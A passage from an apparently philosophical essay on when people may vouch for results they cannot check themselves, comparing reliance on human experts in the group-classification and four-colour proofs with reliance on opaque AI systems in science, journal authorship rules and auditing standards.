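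Habgood-Coote and Tanswell examine two defences of those who vouched for it. The first is that the errors in the papers were "local", meaning that experts could repair them with known methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof "fixable" if the relevant community could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. This is a lower standard than mathematicians usually profess. Nobody has said exactly which errors count as local, but one that takes 1,000 pages to repair does not.

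The other defence is that someone would have noticed a serious mistake or a missing group by now. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when silence can support a belief. There must be a reliable source that would report the news and has had time to find out, and the believer must be in a position to hear the report but have heard none. By this standard, the specialists of 1981 may have been justified in thinking the proof sound, but they could not have known it, because the proof was not sound. Silence is stronger evidence after decades, provided that people were looking for mistakes and missing groups during that time.

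Some of them were not confident that looking would help. Ronald Solomon, another contributor, recalled a colleague asking John Thompson, a leading figure in the field, whether he would ever find a group they had missed if St Peter kept him out of heaven until he did. Thompson replied, "Absolutely not. No chance."

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell develop something like Hardwig's "we know" to explain who knows the proof. They assume that by 2004 each contributor understood their own part and a few people at the centre knew how the parts fitted together, so the community as a whole knew the proof. In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote calls this fragmented knowledge and adds that the whole answer must be available for the group to act on. Outsiders can then know the theorem is true by taking the community's word for it, just as readers of the Higgs boson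 announcement could know that the particle exists by relying on CERN.

Fragmented knowledge can also be lost. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Stephen Smith said in 2015. Since the early 1980s, some of the specialists have been writing a second version of the proof, which they expect to fill eleven volumes. They are correcting errors and publishing much that people had previously carried in their heads.

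### What makes such reliance reasonable

Outsiders who relied on the group theorists had reasons to trust them besides the theorists' own confidence. Careless mathematicians had something to lose, other people had the same skills, and each part of the proof was supposed to have somebody who could check it. Each of these makes it more reasonable to rely on experts, but none is as reliable as it looks.

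Experts may be penalised for signing careless work. Thompson publicly castigated an early paper by Gorenstein and Walter for its "mathematical malapropisms", and an outsider who cannot judge a paper can still see that its author has reason to avoid such a review. But penalties only deter mistakes that somebody is likely to find, and they can lead experts to hide the rest. Hardwig mentions experts who will not admit an error because doing so would undermine their claim to special competence. Experts can also be penalised for accurate testimony. Goldman describes an expert witness regularly hired by defence lawyers, who would damage her reputation with them if she gave weak testimony, even if it was accurate. Penalties are therefore a good reason for trust mainly where other experts inspect the work, and where admitting a mistake is penalised less than being caught concealing it.

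That makes overlapping competence more important. Gorenstein argued that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different perspectives, that they could not have overlooked any significant possibility. But people with the same training may make the same mistakes, and the group theorists were a close circle who shared unpublished papers and techniques. If everyone in the circle would make the same mistake, the further ratio in the calculation above is close to 1, however many of them agree.

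The reward for finding a problem also matters. A new sporadic group would have been a discovery worth publishing, whereas mathematicians who find an error in a paper usually just write to the author, as Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out. The lack of reports of missing groups was therefore better evidence for the list of groups than the lack of reported errors was for the proof. The list did turn out to be more reliable.

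The last support is that somebody can check each part. This is Hardwig's requirement that the chain end with a person who has the evidence (whether it could end with an AI system is a separate question). But people who can check a result do not always do so. Hardwig notes that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy. That is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves them exposed to errors that do not look suspicious.

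A part of the proof may also be missing. Someone could have checked every published paper in the classification line by line and still overlooked the quasithin gap, because the problem was in an unpublished paper. Remmert and Waldecker think that a proof of this kind needs at least one person who has the whole picture in mind. Gorenstein was that person for the classification, and he announced that the proof was finished while the gap remained.

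To deal with this, a society that wanted to vouch for the theorem in 1981 could have asked who was responsible for each part, who besides the author had gone through it, and which parts were still unpublished. The unpublished parts included the work on quasithin groups. Learning group theory would not have helped the society much.

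## Does reliance on experts carry over to AI systems?

A society that asked in 1981 who had proved the classification theorem could have got a name for each part of the proof, whereas the toxicologists' finding that their compound is safe came from a computer program. Hardwig required every chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence, and it is not obvious that a chain running through an AI system does. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers' best account of trust in science does not cover this case.

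### Koskinen's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists who work together need to trust one another, and not merely rely on one another.
2. Trust of this kind is possible only towards agents whom others can hold accountable.
3. When scientists use an essentially opaque AI system, no agent can take full responsibility for the step it performs.
4. So the best current account of trust in science does not cover science that depends on such systems.

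The philosopher Annette Baier drew the distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A scientist who cannot check a colleague's analysis needs the colleague to be honest, as Hardwig stressed, but also to make acceptable trade-offs, such as when deciding how much evidence of harm is enough to call a compound unsafe. Koskinen calls this the "necessary trust view" and adds that scientists keep such trust in check through training, record-keeping and peer review.

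Scientists also use instruments they do not understand. On the necessary trust view, they are trusting the people who built the instruments, as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, agrees that an AI system cannot be the object of trust, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. He thinks the accounts of trust that AI does satisfy are accounts of reliance.

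But Koskinen argues that the builders of a neural network cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results either. One of her examples is an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, printable, psychedelic-looking patch. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, and it is still not entirely clear why. Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to a person, so Boge and Paul Grünke add fundamental opacity, where nobody can know all the relevant elements. Premise 3 requires fundamental opacity, because otherwise the user could trust someone who understands the system.

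Koskinen does not claim that AI results are unreliable, and she does not object to scientists using an opaque system to suggest an idea that they then justify in some other way. Her argument therefore largely does not apply to a proof that Lean has checked, since the justification no longer depends on the system that found the proof, but the toxicologists have no other way to justify their finding.

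Scientists might instead try to treat the AI system as part of their own thinking. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and that people do not usually check their own memories before relying on them. Koskinen replies that a scientist who uses a familiar instrument without thinking can still step back and explain it, or find someone who can, but that this is impossible with an opaque system. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human partner to be able to respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen writes that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but not if it made a less conspicuous mistake. For example, an estimate of a safe dose that is wrong by a factor of two looks much like a correct one.

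### Responsibility without full understanding

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects premise 3. He thinks Koskinen assumes that taking responsibility for a system requires knowing everything relevant about how it produces its output. A weaker requirement would be the ability to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers can meet this weaker requirement without understanding every computation.

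Peters gives two examples. In the first, a three-year-old damages someone's property, and his parents are liable even though they don't know what went on in his brain. This example doesn't fully support Peters's argument, because the parents may have to pay for the damage, but their liability is no reason to believe the boy if he says a compound is safe. The second example is better. Researchers cannot observe all of their own thinking, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

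Koskinen partly anticipated this. A scientist's justification for a claim need not describe the thoughts that led to it, but it must be public so that others can examine it. For the output of an opaque system, there may be no such justification, only an approximate analysis after the fact. Peters answers that researchers' stated reasons are often rationalisations too. "Explainable AI" tools, which estimate what influenced a system's output, can provide something similar.

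In her response, which Peters quotes in his second reply, Koskinen denied that the two are on a par. She argued that when a researcher classifies data, someone must be able to explain the criteria for individual classifications on request, and that explainable AI does not make this possible. Peters had also objected that her view relieves developers of responsibility. She replied that they are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility".

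In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports it by pointing to the plaques, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Explainable AI tools can likewise highlight parts of the scan and report how the model was trained and how accurate it is. Developers can test whether a highlighted feature mattered, for instance by masking it and seeing whether the model's performance falls. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof, and suggests that trust and responsibility should come in degrees. He also denies having said that reliability is enough. He says developers must, among other things, work with scientific experts and ensure that the explanations are sufficiently faithful to what the model does.

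The radiologist is a good example, but it works because other radiologists know what plaques mean. They can look at the scan and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, however she reached it, and they could do the same if software had highlighted the plaques. But suppose a tool shows that the toxicology system's answer depended on 300 interacting measurements. The developers might confirm this by masking the measurements, but no toxicologist could say whether they are a good reason to think the compound is safe.

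Peters is right that responsibility doesn't require full understanding, and his rejection of premise 3 succeeds when experts can assess the grounds for a finding once they see them. When they can't, his argument depends mostly on his requirement that the system be reliable, and somebody has to establish that it is.

His weaker requirement also fits developers much better than outside signatories. OpenAI designs, monitors and controls its models, so by this standard it could take responsibility for the ten results it published in August. A panel of toxicologists that has only received an answer from an AI system does not design, monitor or control that system.

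### Reliability without trust

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, objects to premise 1 instead, at least as it applies to AI. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists do not need trust to rely on an opaque system, but do need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it adequately.

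In Ortmann's account, scientists still rely on trust, but they trust the evaluators who tested the system rather than anyone who understands how it works. These evaluators can say what they tested and answer for their mistakes, so it no longer matters much whether anyone can take full responsibility for the computation. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier justified reliance on opaque simulations by validation, past successes and expert knowledge, and Koskinen objected that they said nothing about who was responsible. Ortmann's appeal to trustworthy evaluators seems to meet that objection.

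Rejecting premise 1 works for AlphaFold2, because researchers can repeatedly compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have determined independently. Biologists behave as though they accept this. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, reports that AlphaFold has nearly 50,000 citations, and that the protest was over restricted access to its successor, AlphaFold 3, rather than over giving the task to a machine. Ortmann's view would explain that complaint, since outsiders cannot evaluate a system they cannot run.

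The argument is harder to extend to a finding unlike any that people have checked before. If the compound belongs to a new chemical class, the evaluators may have no suitable context in which to test the system. They also face the trade-offs that Koskinen worried about. They can measure how many toxic compounds the system rates safe and decide whether that number is acceptable, but an average error rate may hide failures on compounds that harm only children.

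Even good evidence of reliability may not give a signatory knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, which requires accepting that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts, even though the systems are often very reliable. If the second paper is right, the toxicologists could have good grounds to put the chance of safety at 95% without knowing that the compound is safe. They would then do better to sign a graded endorsement than an outright assertion.

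Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives a reason to be careful about what tests establish. He writes about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on it. But he thinks the justification is of a new kind, because three familiar ones fail:

- **Past accuracy.** Developers usually test a model on data that they held back from training. Models that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use. In many fields, cases that look too rare to matter also turn up fairly often. Because the model is opaque, scientists can't inspect it to find out where it will fail.
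- **The reliability of instruments.** Radiation causes a charge to form in a Geiger counter. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain their telescopes, but the lenses bent light in the same way regardless. Simulations have no such physical link to what they describe, but they use mathematical methods whose limits people understand. A neural network has neither support.
- **The reliability of experts.** An expert's claims are reliable because the expert has good reasons for them. Scientists do not stand in the same relation to the processes behind a network's output.

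Duede and Ortmann disagree less than this might suggest, since both allow that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque system. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise argues that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI if they have a sound inductive basis. Duede argues that a high score on held-back data isn't yet a sound basis, because the next case may differ from the data in ways that nobody has noticed. A panel can leave open whether this calls for a new philosophical category, but it needs to ask whether the evaluators tested the system on compounds like this one.

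### Can an AI system be an expert?

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more optimistic about the comparison with human experts. A patient who follows a specialist's advice acts on reasoning that is opaque to her, even when her life depends on it. Ross thinks this deference is reasonable mainly because of the nature of expertise and the institutions that certify experts, not because of faith in the experts' moral goodness. So on her view, outsiders can do without much of the moral trust in premise 1.

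She adapts Hardwig's account to say when people may use opaque AI in matters that affect human welfare. The task must be one that neither people nor transparent models have done on the same scale, and that transparent models cannot practically do. It must also be impossible to explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. Finally, the benefits must outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not attempting the task.

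The conditions about scale, transparency and time show when opacity is excusable, but a model that guesses at random could satisfy them, so they do not show that the output is true. Hardwig's layperson also has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, calls AI systems "pseudoexperts" and points out that most of philosophers' vocabulary for these questions assumes human beings. It is unclear, for example, what "has good reasons" would mean for a protein predictor.

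Ross hopes that certification and agreement among independent models could instead justify relying on AI systems. She concedes that the bodies that certify doctors and lawyers earned their standing over a long time, and that AI has no comparable history. She tentatively suggests counting a network's training epochs, its passes through the training data, as a substitute for the passage of time. This seems wrong. A doctor's years in practice are evidence of her competence because other people can see whether her patients recover, but repeated passes through the same data don't test a network on new cases.

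### What an institution could supply from outside

Certification would have to make up for several differences between an AI system and a human expert, one of which is that the system has no reputation or career to lose. A regulator can fine the developer, and a certifying body can withdraw its approval, so the developer has a reason to test thoroughly. But a doctor who fears for her licence may also stop over one odd scan and ask a colleague about it. Penalties on a developer produce that caution only if the developer can build it into the system, and a developer whose customers pay for answers may not want too much of it. Koskinen's second premise still stands because an institution cannot make the system accountable, although it can check from outside how often the system declines to answer.

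Another difference is that copies of an AI system, and related models, tend to share errors. When a toxicologist has a mistaken belief about a class of compounds, her colleagues may not share it, but every copy of an AI system will tend to make the same mistake. The roughly 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were copies of one model, so their agreement would have been much weaker evidence than the agreement of 10,000 mathematicians. Shared errors can also be quicker to correct, since a developer can update all the copies.

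Ross proposes developing several models with different architectures and training data, and checking whether they converge. That is sensible, but models with different designs can still make the same errors. Koskinen reports that the toaster patch fooled every type of image classifier that Brown and colleagues attacked. They designed the patch to mislead classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how often models share mistakes in ordinary use.

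An institution could measure how often the models it wants to use make the same errors. Suppose it tests two systems on 1,000 known toxins, and each wrongly rates 100 of them safe. If the errors were independent, both systems would be wrong on about 10 compounds. If they are both wrong on 60, then the second system rates safe 60% of the toxins that the first wrongly rates safe, rather than 10%.

Assume also that each system passes 90% of safe compounds, independently of the other, and that a new compound is initially as likely to be safe as not. The verdicts would then change the probability of safety as follows:

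| Verdicts of "safe" from | Calculation of the odds | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The first system alone | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 90% |
| The first system and an exact copy | 9 × 1 = 9 | 90% |
| The first system and one that shares 60 of its 100 errors | 9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 13.5 | 93% |
| The first system and an independent one | 9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 81 | 99% |

The second system is equally accurate in the last two rows, so the institution has to compare which compounds each system gets wrong. It can also commission models from separate developers, but it can't easily make them independent if all the developers train on the same published toxicology, including its mistakes. It can count shared errors only on compounds whose toxicity is already known, and by Duede's argument, the overlap might be quite different on new ones.

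An AI system's competence can also be less predictable than a person's. A toxicologist who has passed difficult examinations can usually be relied on for the easier parts of the subject, whereas a classifier that outperforms experts on most photographs may mistake a printed patch for a toaster. An institution can respond by certifying a system for a narrow purpose and testing it close to the limits of that purpose. It then has to stop people from using the certificate for other purposes. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, observes that scientists have a history of taking marks of credibility out of context and using them unsuitably. She calls this "inference by false ascent" and warns that AI tools for evaluating research are particularly prone to it. For example, a panel assessing risks to the heart might take reassurance from a certificate that covers only predictions of liver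 damage. Careful wording would help prevent this, but a certificate cannot list undiscovered weaknesses.

The most serious difference for a signatory is that there may be no peer who can check the finding. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that answers are fragile when they come without surveyable information about how anyone reached them, and that at the research frontier somebody very skilled has to check them. An institution can often provide that person by paying specialists or training new ones. It could also use a second AI system as a reviewer, though the two systems may share errors. But if the finding depends on a fundamentally opaque pattern, hiring or training more toxicologists will not help, because none of them will be able to follow it. The chain of reliance then ends with the people who tested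 the system. They have evidence of how it performed on other compounds, but their only evidence about this compound is the system's answer.

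## Must a signatory understand a result to answer for it?

Suppose the toxicologists sign anyway, and a doctor asks them why they think the compound is safe. They can tell her that the system was right about 190 of its last 200 compounds and that competent people tested it, but they can't tell her what the compound does in the liver. Whether that answer should satisfy her depends on what it takes to answer for a finding.

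On a strong view of answerability, the panel must be able to explain why the compound is safe. If it cannot follow the argument for a finding, it can only pass the finding on. On a weaker view, the panel can answer for the finding by giving good reasons to trust it, even if nobody on the panel can explain why it is true.

### First-order and second-order reasons

First-order reasons bear directly on whether a claim is true. If rats stayed healthy on a hundred times the proposed dose of a compound, that is a first-order reason to think it is safe. Second-order reasons, such as a source's track record, are reasons to think the source is right about the claim. Hardwig's layperson had only second-order reasons for believing that laetrile does not cure cancer.

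Journal editors tend to think that signatories must understand a result to answer for it. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among editors of statistics and medical journals in August 2026. The panellists kept asking whether authors understood their work, had verified it and could answer for every claim in it. One of them, Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine*, compared AI to a research assistant whose output the researcher must understand.

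There is a good reason for this, since an author who doesn't understand a proof can't tell a fatal objection from a silly one. But journals that applied the strong view strictly would rule out a lot of ordinary science. Probably none of the 99 physicists behind the charm paper Hardwig discusses could have given first-order reasons for all of it.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, take a more moderate position. For any claim g, they write P(g) = 1 if a researcher presents it as warranted, and V(g) = 1 if people have completed the checks that a claim of that kind needs. R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. Their rule is:

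P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

In words, however much of the work an AI system did, nobody should present a claim as warranted until people have finished checking it and at least one person takes responsibility for it. The people in R(g) must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference and be ready to defend or reconsider it, but they need not be able to redo every technical step. A senior physicist on a large experiment could plausibly meet this standard, but the toxicologists could not, because the essential chain depends on a pattern that none of them can follow.

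The reasons the doctor may demand seem to depend on what she asks. If she asks "How do you know?", the panel can properly answer with second-order reasons, provided that they are good ones and the panel doesn't present them as toxicology. She gives her own patients the same kind of answer whenever she prescribes a drug because a regulator approved it.

But suppose she says that two chemically similar compounds caused liver failure, and asks why this one should be different. The panel can't answer her by citing the system's overall record, because she has given a reason to think this compound may be an unusual case. Sometimes a better second-order reason will do, such as evidence that the system is equally accurate on compounds that resemble dangerous ones. Otherwise she is entitled to a first-order reason, or to an admission that nobody has one. The panel may get that reason from somebody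 else, so its members needn't understand the finding themselves. If nobody can supply one, the panel should lower its confidence or withdraw the finding.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that a track record is never enough for scientific knowledge. It compares relying on one to holding a lottery ticket, because knowing that only one ticket in a million wins doesn't amount to knowing that yours will lose. Nor would anyone give a Nobel Prize to a guru who kept correctly predicting future discoveries. The paper concludes that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it derives from a principle that is itself scientific knowledge. Its defence of AlphaFold therefore relies on a principle that no human can access, so the panel cannot state that principle in answer to the doctor.

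### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this on a large scale over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, and in 1879 Alfred Bray Kempe published what he thought was a proof.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. He then looked for an unavoidable list of arrangements of countries, meaning that every map contains at least one of them. Each arrangement also had to be reducible, meaning that it cannot appear in the smallest map that needs five colours. Such a list would prove that no map needs five colours, because the smallest map that did would have to contain one of the arrangements and could not contain any of them. The arrangements on Kempe's list were a country with two, three, four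 or five neighbours. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood showed that the argument failed for a country with five neighbours.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a proof with the same strategy but a list of 1,482 arrangements, using 1,200 hours of time on three computers. They estimated that a person could check in a couple of months that the list was unavoidable, but thought it virtually impossible to check by hand that every arrangement was reducible. The journal's referees checked the first part by working through Appel and Haken's notes and the second by running an independent computer program.

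Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection that the audience at an early talk split by age. People over forty did not believe that a proof by computer could be correct, and people under forty did not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations could be. The younger group had some reason for doubt, because the error that a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found in the 1980s was in the part that people could check by hand. Appel and Haken replied that it did not affect the result.

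### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem as a proof had changed the meaning of the word. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument, traditional proofs convince people, who can also survey and formalise them. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, because checking its calculations would take longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians accept it partly because they trust computers, and that trust rests on empirical facts about how the machines behave. Running the program was therefore a kind of experiment, and the theorem is the first that mathematicians have known a posteriori, meaning from experience.

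Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "surveying" a proof to mean sometimes taking it in at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. They suggest using Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof lacked only local surveyability. Anyone who follows Kempe's strategy can see why a list with the two properties would prove the theorem.

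Philosophers criticized Tymoczko's argument on several grounds. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician produces a proof that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same should be true of a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation always has an empirical side. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on not having made a mistake. Swart (1980) thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, although he also proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. Much later, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people who rely on the computer know the theorem only a posteriori, but he added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's.

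Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Prawitz is more useful to a signatory, who needs to know what they are relying on. A mathematician who vouches for the four-colour theorem relies partly on second-order reasons for trusting programs and machines. Those reasons may be excellent, and understanding an argument doesn't guarantee that it is correct, since Kempe followed every step of his own and was wrong.

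Appel and Haken could also answer more questions than the toxicologists can. They could explain exactly what the program had tested for any of the 1,482 arrangements, and a doubter could write another program to repeat the test. Such proofs still work this way. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, posted in March 2026 by six researchers in Denmark, Canada and Japan, is a new computer proof with 8,202 arrangements. It relies on lemmas stating that a certain program, given a certain input, yields a certain output. The researchers published the code so that any sceptical reader could run it.

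### Believed correct, but hard to learn from

Mathematicians were in almost the opposite position with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean had checked every step, but people could not yet see why the steps together gave the result. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it did not separate the important parts from the routine ones, and said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Yet he reported a consensus that the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. This is a second-order reason, and probably the only one most mathematicians had.

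James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof, and said the problem had never been only about getting an answer. Tristan Buckmaster, whose dispute with OpenAI gave him reason to be harsh, called the paper terribly written. He admitted that he had rushed out his own AI-assisted results and that they were not very well written, but said their introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

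The mathematician William Thurston thought that the four-colour controversy also had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Such doubts probably mattered more than he thought. Ellen Gethner of the University of Colorado recalls people asking whether a surge of electricity could have made the computer miss the one arrangement that mattered, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Thurston's description fits the Navier–Stokes case better, since few of the mathematicians who complained about the paper thought it was wrong.

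A mathematician who vouched for the Navier–Stokes result that September could have pointed to the Lean check if asked "How do you know?" or if someone objected to any particular step. Someone who asked for the main idea of the proof would have got a much poorer answer, but asking for the main idea doesn't challenge the claim.

### What the rules require of authors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) states that responsibility for the correctness of published research "remains exclusively with the human authors" even if they used automated techniques. They are also solely responsible for the completeness of their citations. The working group behind the declaration considers openness to independent verification one of the characteristic values of mathematics, and holds that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand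 an argument.

This rule makes clear who must answer for a proof, but not how they could. It works well when an author checks a lemma they got from an AI system. If no human can check the proof, a would-be author must either take responsibility for something they can't assess or leave their name off. OpenAI listed no human authors for its ten results in August, so the rule applied to nobody, although the company accepted responsibility.

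The Declaration's advice to mathematical organisations is more helpful here. It suggests that when authors use automated techniques, organisations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. Only the human description requires somebody to understand the proof. A formal check could give an organisation a strong second-order reason to accept the result even if nobody understands the proof.

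Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose long-standing criteria require every author to have contributed substantially, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version and accepted accountability for all aspects of the work. The Committee explains accountability as making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any questions about accuracy or integrity, which is less demanding than the strong view. A statistician on a drug trial can do that by referring a question about surgery to the surgeon. Authors should also be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

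That arrangement assumes that a person is responsible for every part. The ICMJE does not accept AI systems as authors, because they cannot be responsible for the work, and it tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and be wrong. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, also makes authors fully responsible for anything an AI tool wrote for them. But careful review won't reveal a subtle error in an answer that nobody can follow. The medical journal *JAMA* goes further and requires authors to verify all AI outputs, as Yan and colleagues report. Toxicologists who could do this would not need to take the output on trust.

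An audience member at the editors' panel asked how journals should assign credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be an author. Two of the editors, Lan Wang and Minge Xie, acknowledged that AI might eventually do a major share of the intellectual work, which current authorship rules can't accommodate.

### Papers that no author can answer for as a whole

The rules also fit some human research badly. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg have written about "radically collaborative" research, such as clinical trials at many sites, where no author can answer for the whole paper. Researchers at different sites make many small choices about methods, some of which involve value judgements, such as how bad it would be to miss a side effect. Nobody at the centre could reconstruct all these choices. Huebner and his colleagues treat this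 as a serious problem for accountability.

Such papers give a panel a precedent for relying on colleagues, but not for signing a finding that none of its members can answer for. In a clinical trial, somebody made each choice and could at least in principle explain it, but nobody chose how the toxicology system weighs its measurements. If accountability is weak when the people who know the reasons are hard to find, it is weaker still when there are no such people.

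Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright would relax the rules much further. In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021), they argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions that are false, that they have no justification for believing and that they don't believe. Their argument is roughly that science does better in the long run if researchers can put forward unlikely ideas for others to test. If so, rules that make authors responsible for correctness are stricter than science needs.

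But Dang and Bright's argument depends on readers treating a conclusion as something to test. The mathematicians who read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may do that, but patients who take a drug do not. So a body with no first-order reasons for accepting an AI system's finding could publish it as a proposal for other experts to examine, but the argument does not justify vouching for it.

### What understanding adds

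People often want to understand a result for reasons that have little to do with answering for it. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six researchers behind the 2026 four-colour proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it. He doesn't need one to be confident that the theorem is true. The new proof is valuable mainly for what it reveals about the structure of maps, and it gives a much faster way to colour large ones. Maynard is disappointed with the Navier–Stokes paper largely because he misses out on insights like these. That is a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't show that someone who vouched for the result had failed to answer for it.

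Understanding a result helps a signatory notice errors, but less reliably than one might hope. Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof by following the argument, but only after the proof had been in print for 11 years.

Understanding a result also helps a signatory say where it stops applying. The four-colour theorem assumes that every country is a single connected region. As Appel and Haken point out, if countries can have detached territories, it is not hard to draw five that all border one another. Someone who knew only that a computer had verified "the four-colour theorem" might wrongly promise a mapmaker that four colours will always be enough. To avoid this mistake, a signatory has to understand the claim but not the proof, and any signatory should be able to do that. The toxicologists should know whether "safe" covers children, even if they can't follow how the system reached its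 answer.

When a result turns out to be wrong, people who understand the argument may be able to repair it or save part of it. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Kempe's way of swapping colours is still central to proofs of the theorem. The toxicologists would find this much harder. If patients on the compound developed liver damage, the panel could withdraw its finding, but without new evidence it couldn't say whether half the dose would be safe or which patients could go on taking it. It could ask the system, but would then be relying on a source that had just been wrong about the same compound.

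## What do professions require before someone signs for work they did not do?

Accountants, actuaries and engineers regularly sign for work that somebody else did, and some of it lies outside their expertise. An accountant who audits an oil company, for example, has to judge whether it has valued its reserves fairly, and few accountants know much geology. These professions have rules for signing such work, written mostly for human sources, and a panel of toxicologists signing for an AI finding could borrow from those rules.

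### Auditors and their experts

The oil company's auditor can hire a petroleum engineer. In many countries the auditor must then follow International Standard on Auditing 620, which comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The auditor has to evaluate whether the engineer is competent and objective, and must learn enough about the field to define the work and judge the result. The standard, which the IAASB (2026) amended in January, then requires the auditor to evaluate three things about the engineer's work:

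1. whether the conclusions are reasonable and consistent with the other audit evidence;
2. whether any significant assumptions and methods are reasonable in the circumstances;
3. whether any significant source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

Under the standard, using the engineer's work does not reduce the auditor's responsibility. The Hong Kong version, published by the local accountants' institute (HKICPA), gives the auditor "sole responsibility for the audit opinion expressed". An auditor who gives a clean opinion must not mention the expert in the report unless the law requires it, presumably because readers might think the two share responsibility.

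The January amendments added an explicit ban on using an expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or the auditor cannot reduce threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. The ban covers audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB notes that ethical rules may also forbid auditors to use an expert whose competence or objectivity they cannot determine.

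The US rules are similar but more graduated. Under *AS 1210*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of American public companies, the auditor should assess a specialist's licence, experience and reputation, and should not use one who lacks the necessary skill. If the specialist has ties to the company, the auditor should either hire somebody else or do extra checking, with more checking the less objective the specialist is.

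An AI system doesn't fit either standard's definition of an expert. The IAASB defines an expert as "an individual or organization" with expertise in another field, and the PCAOB defines one as a person or firm. The developer of the toxicology system is an organisation, but its expertise may be in building models rather than toxicology.

If the toxicologists applied the auditors' tests to the system anyway, they could measure its competence on compounds whose toxicity is known and check the source data. They would struggle with the second item on the list, because nobody can say whether a method that depends on 300 interacting measurements is reasonable. Objectivity could also be a problem. For example, the IAASB says an auditor may be unable to use an expert who played a significant role in preparing the information under audit. Similarly, if the manufacturer had used the same AI system to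 choose the compound, the panel would be relying on the system to assess its own choice.

### Actuaries and other people's models

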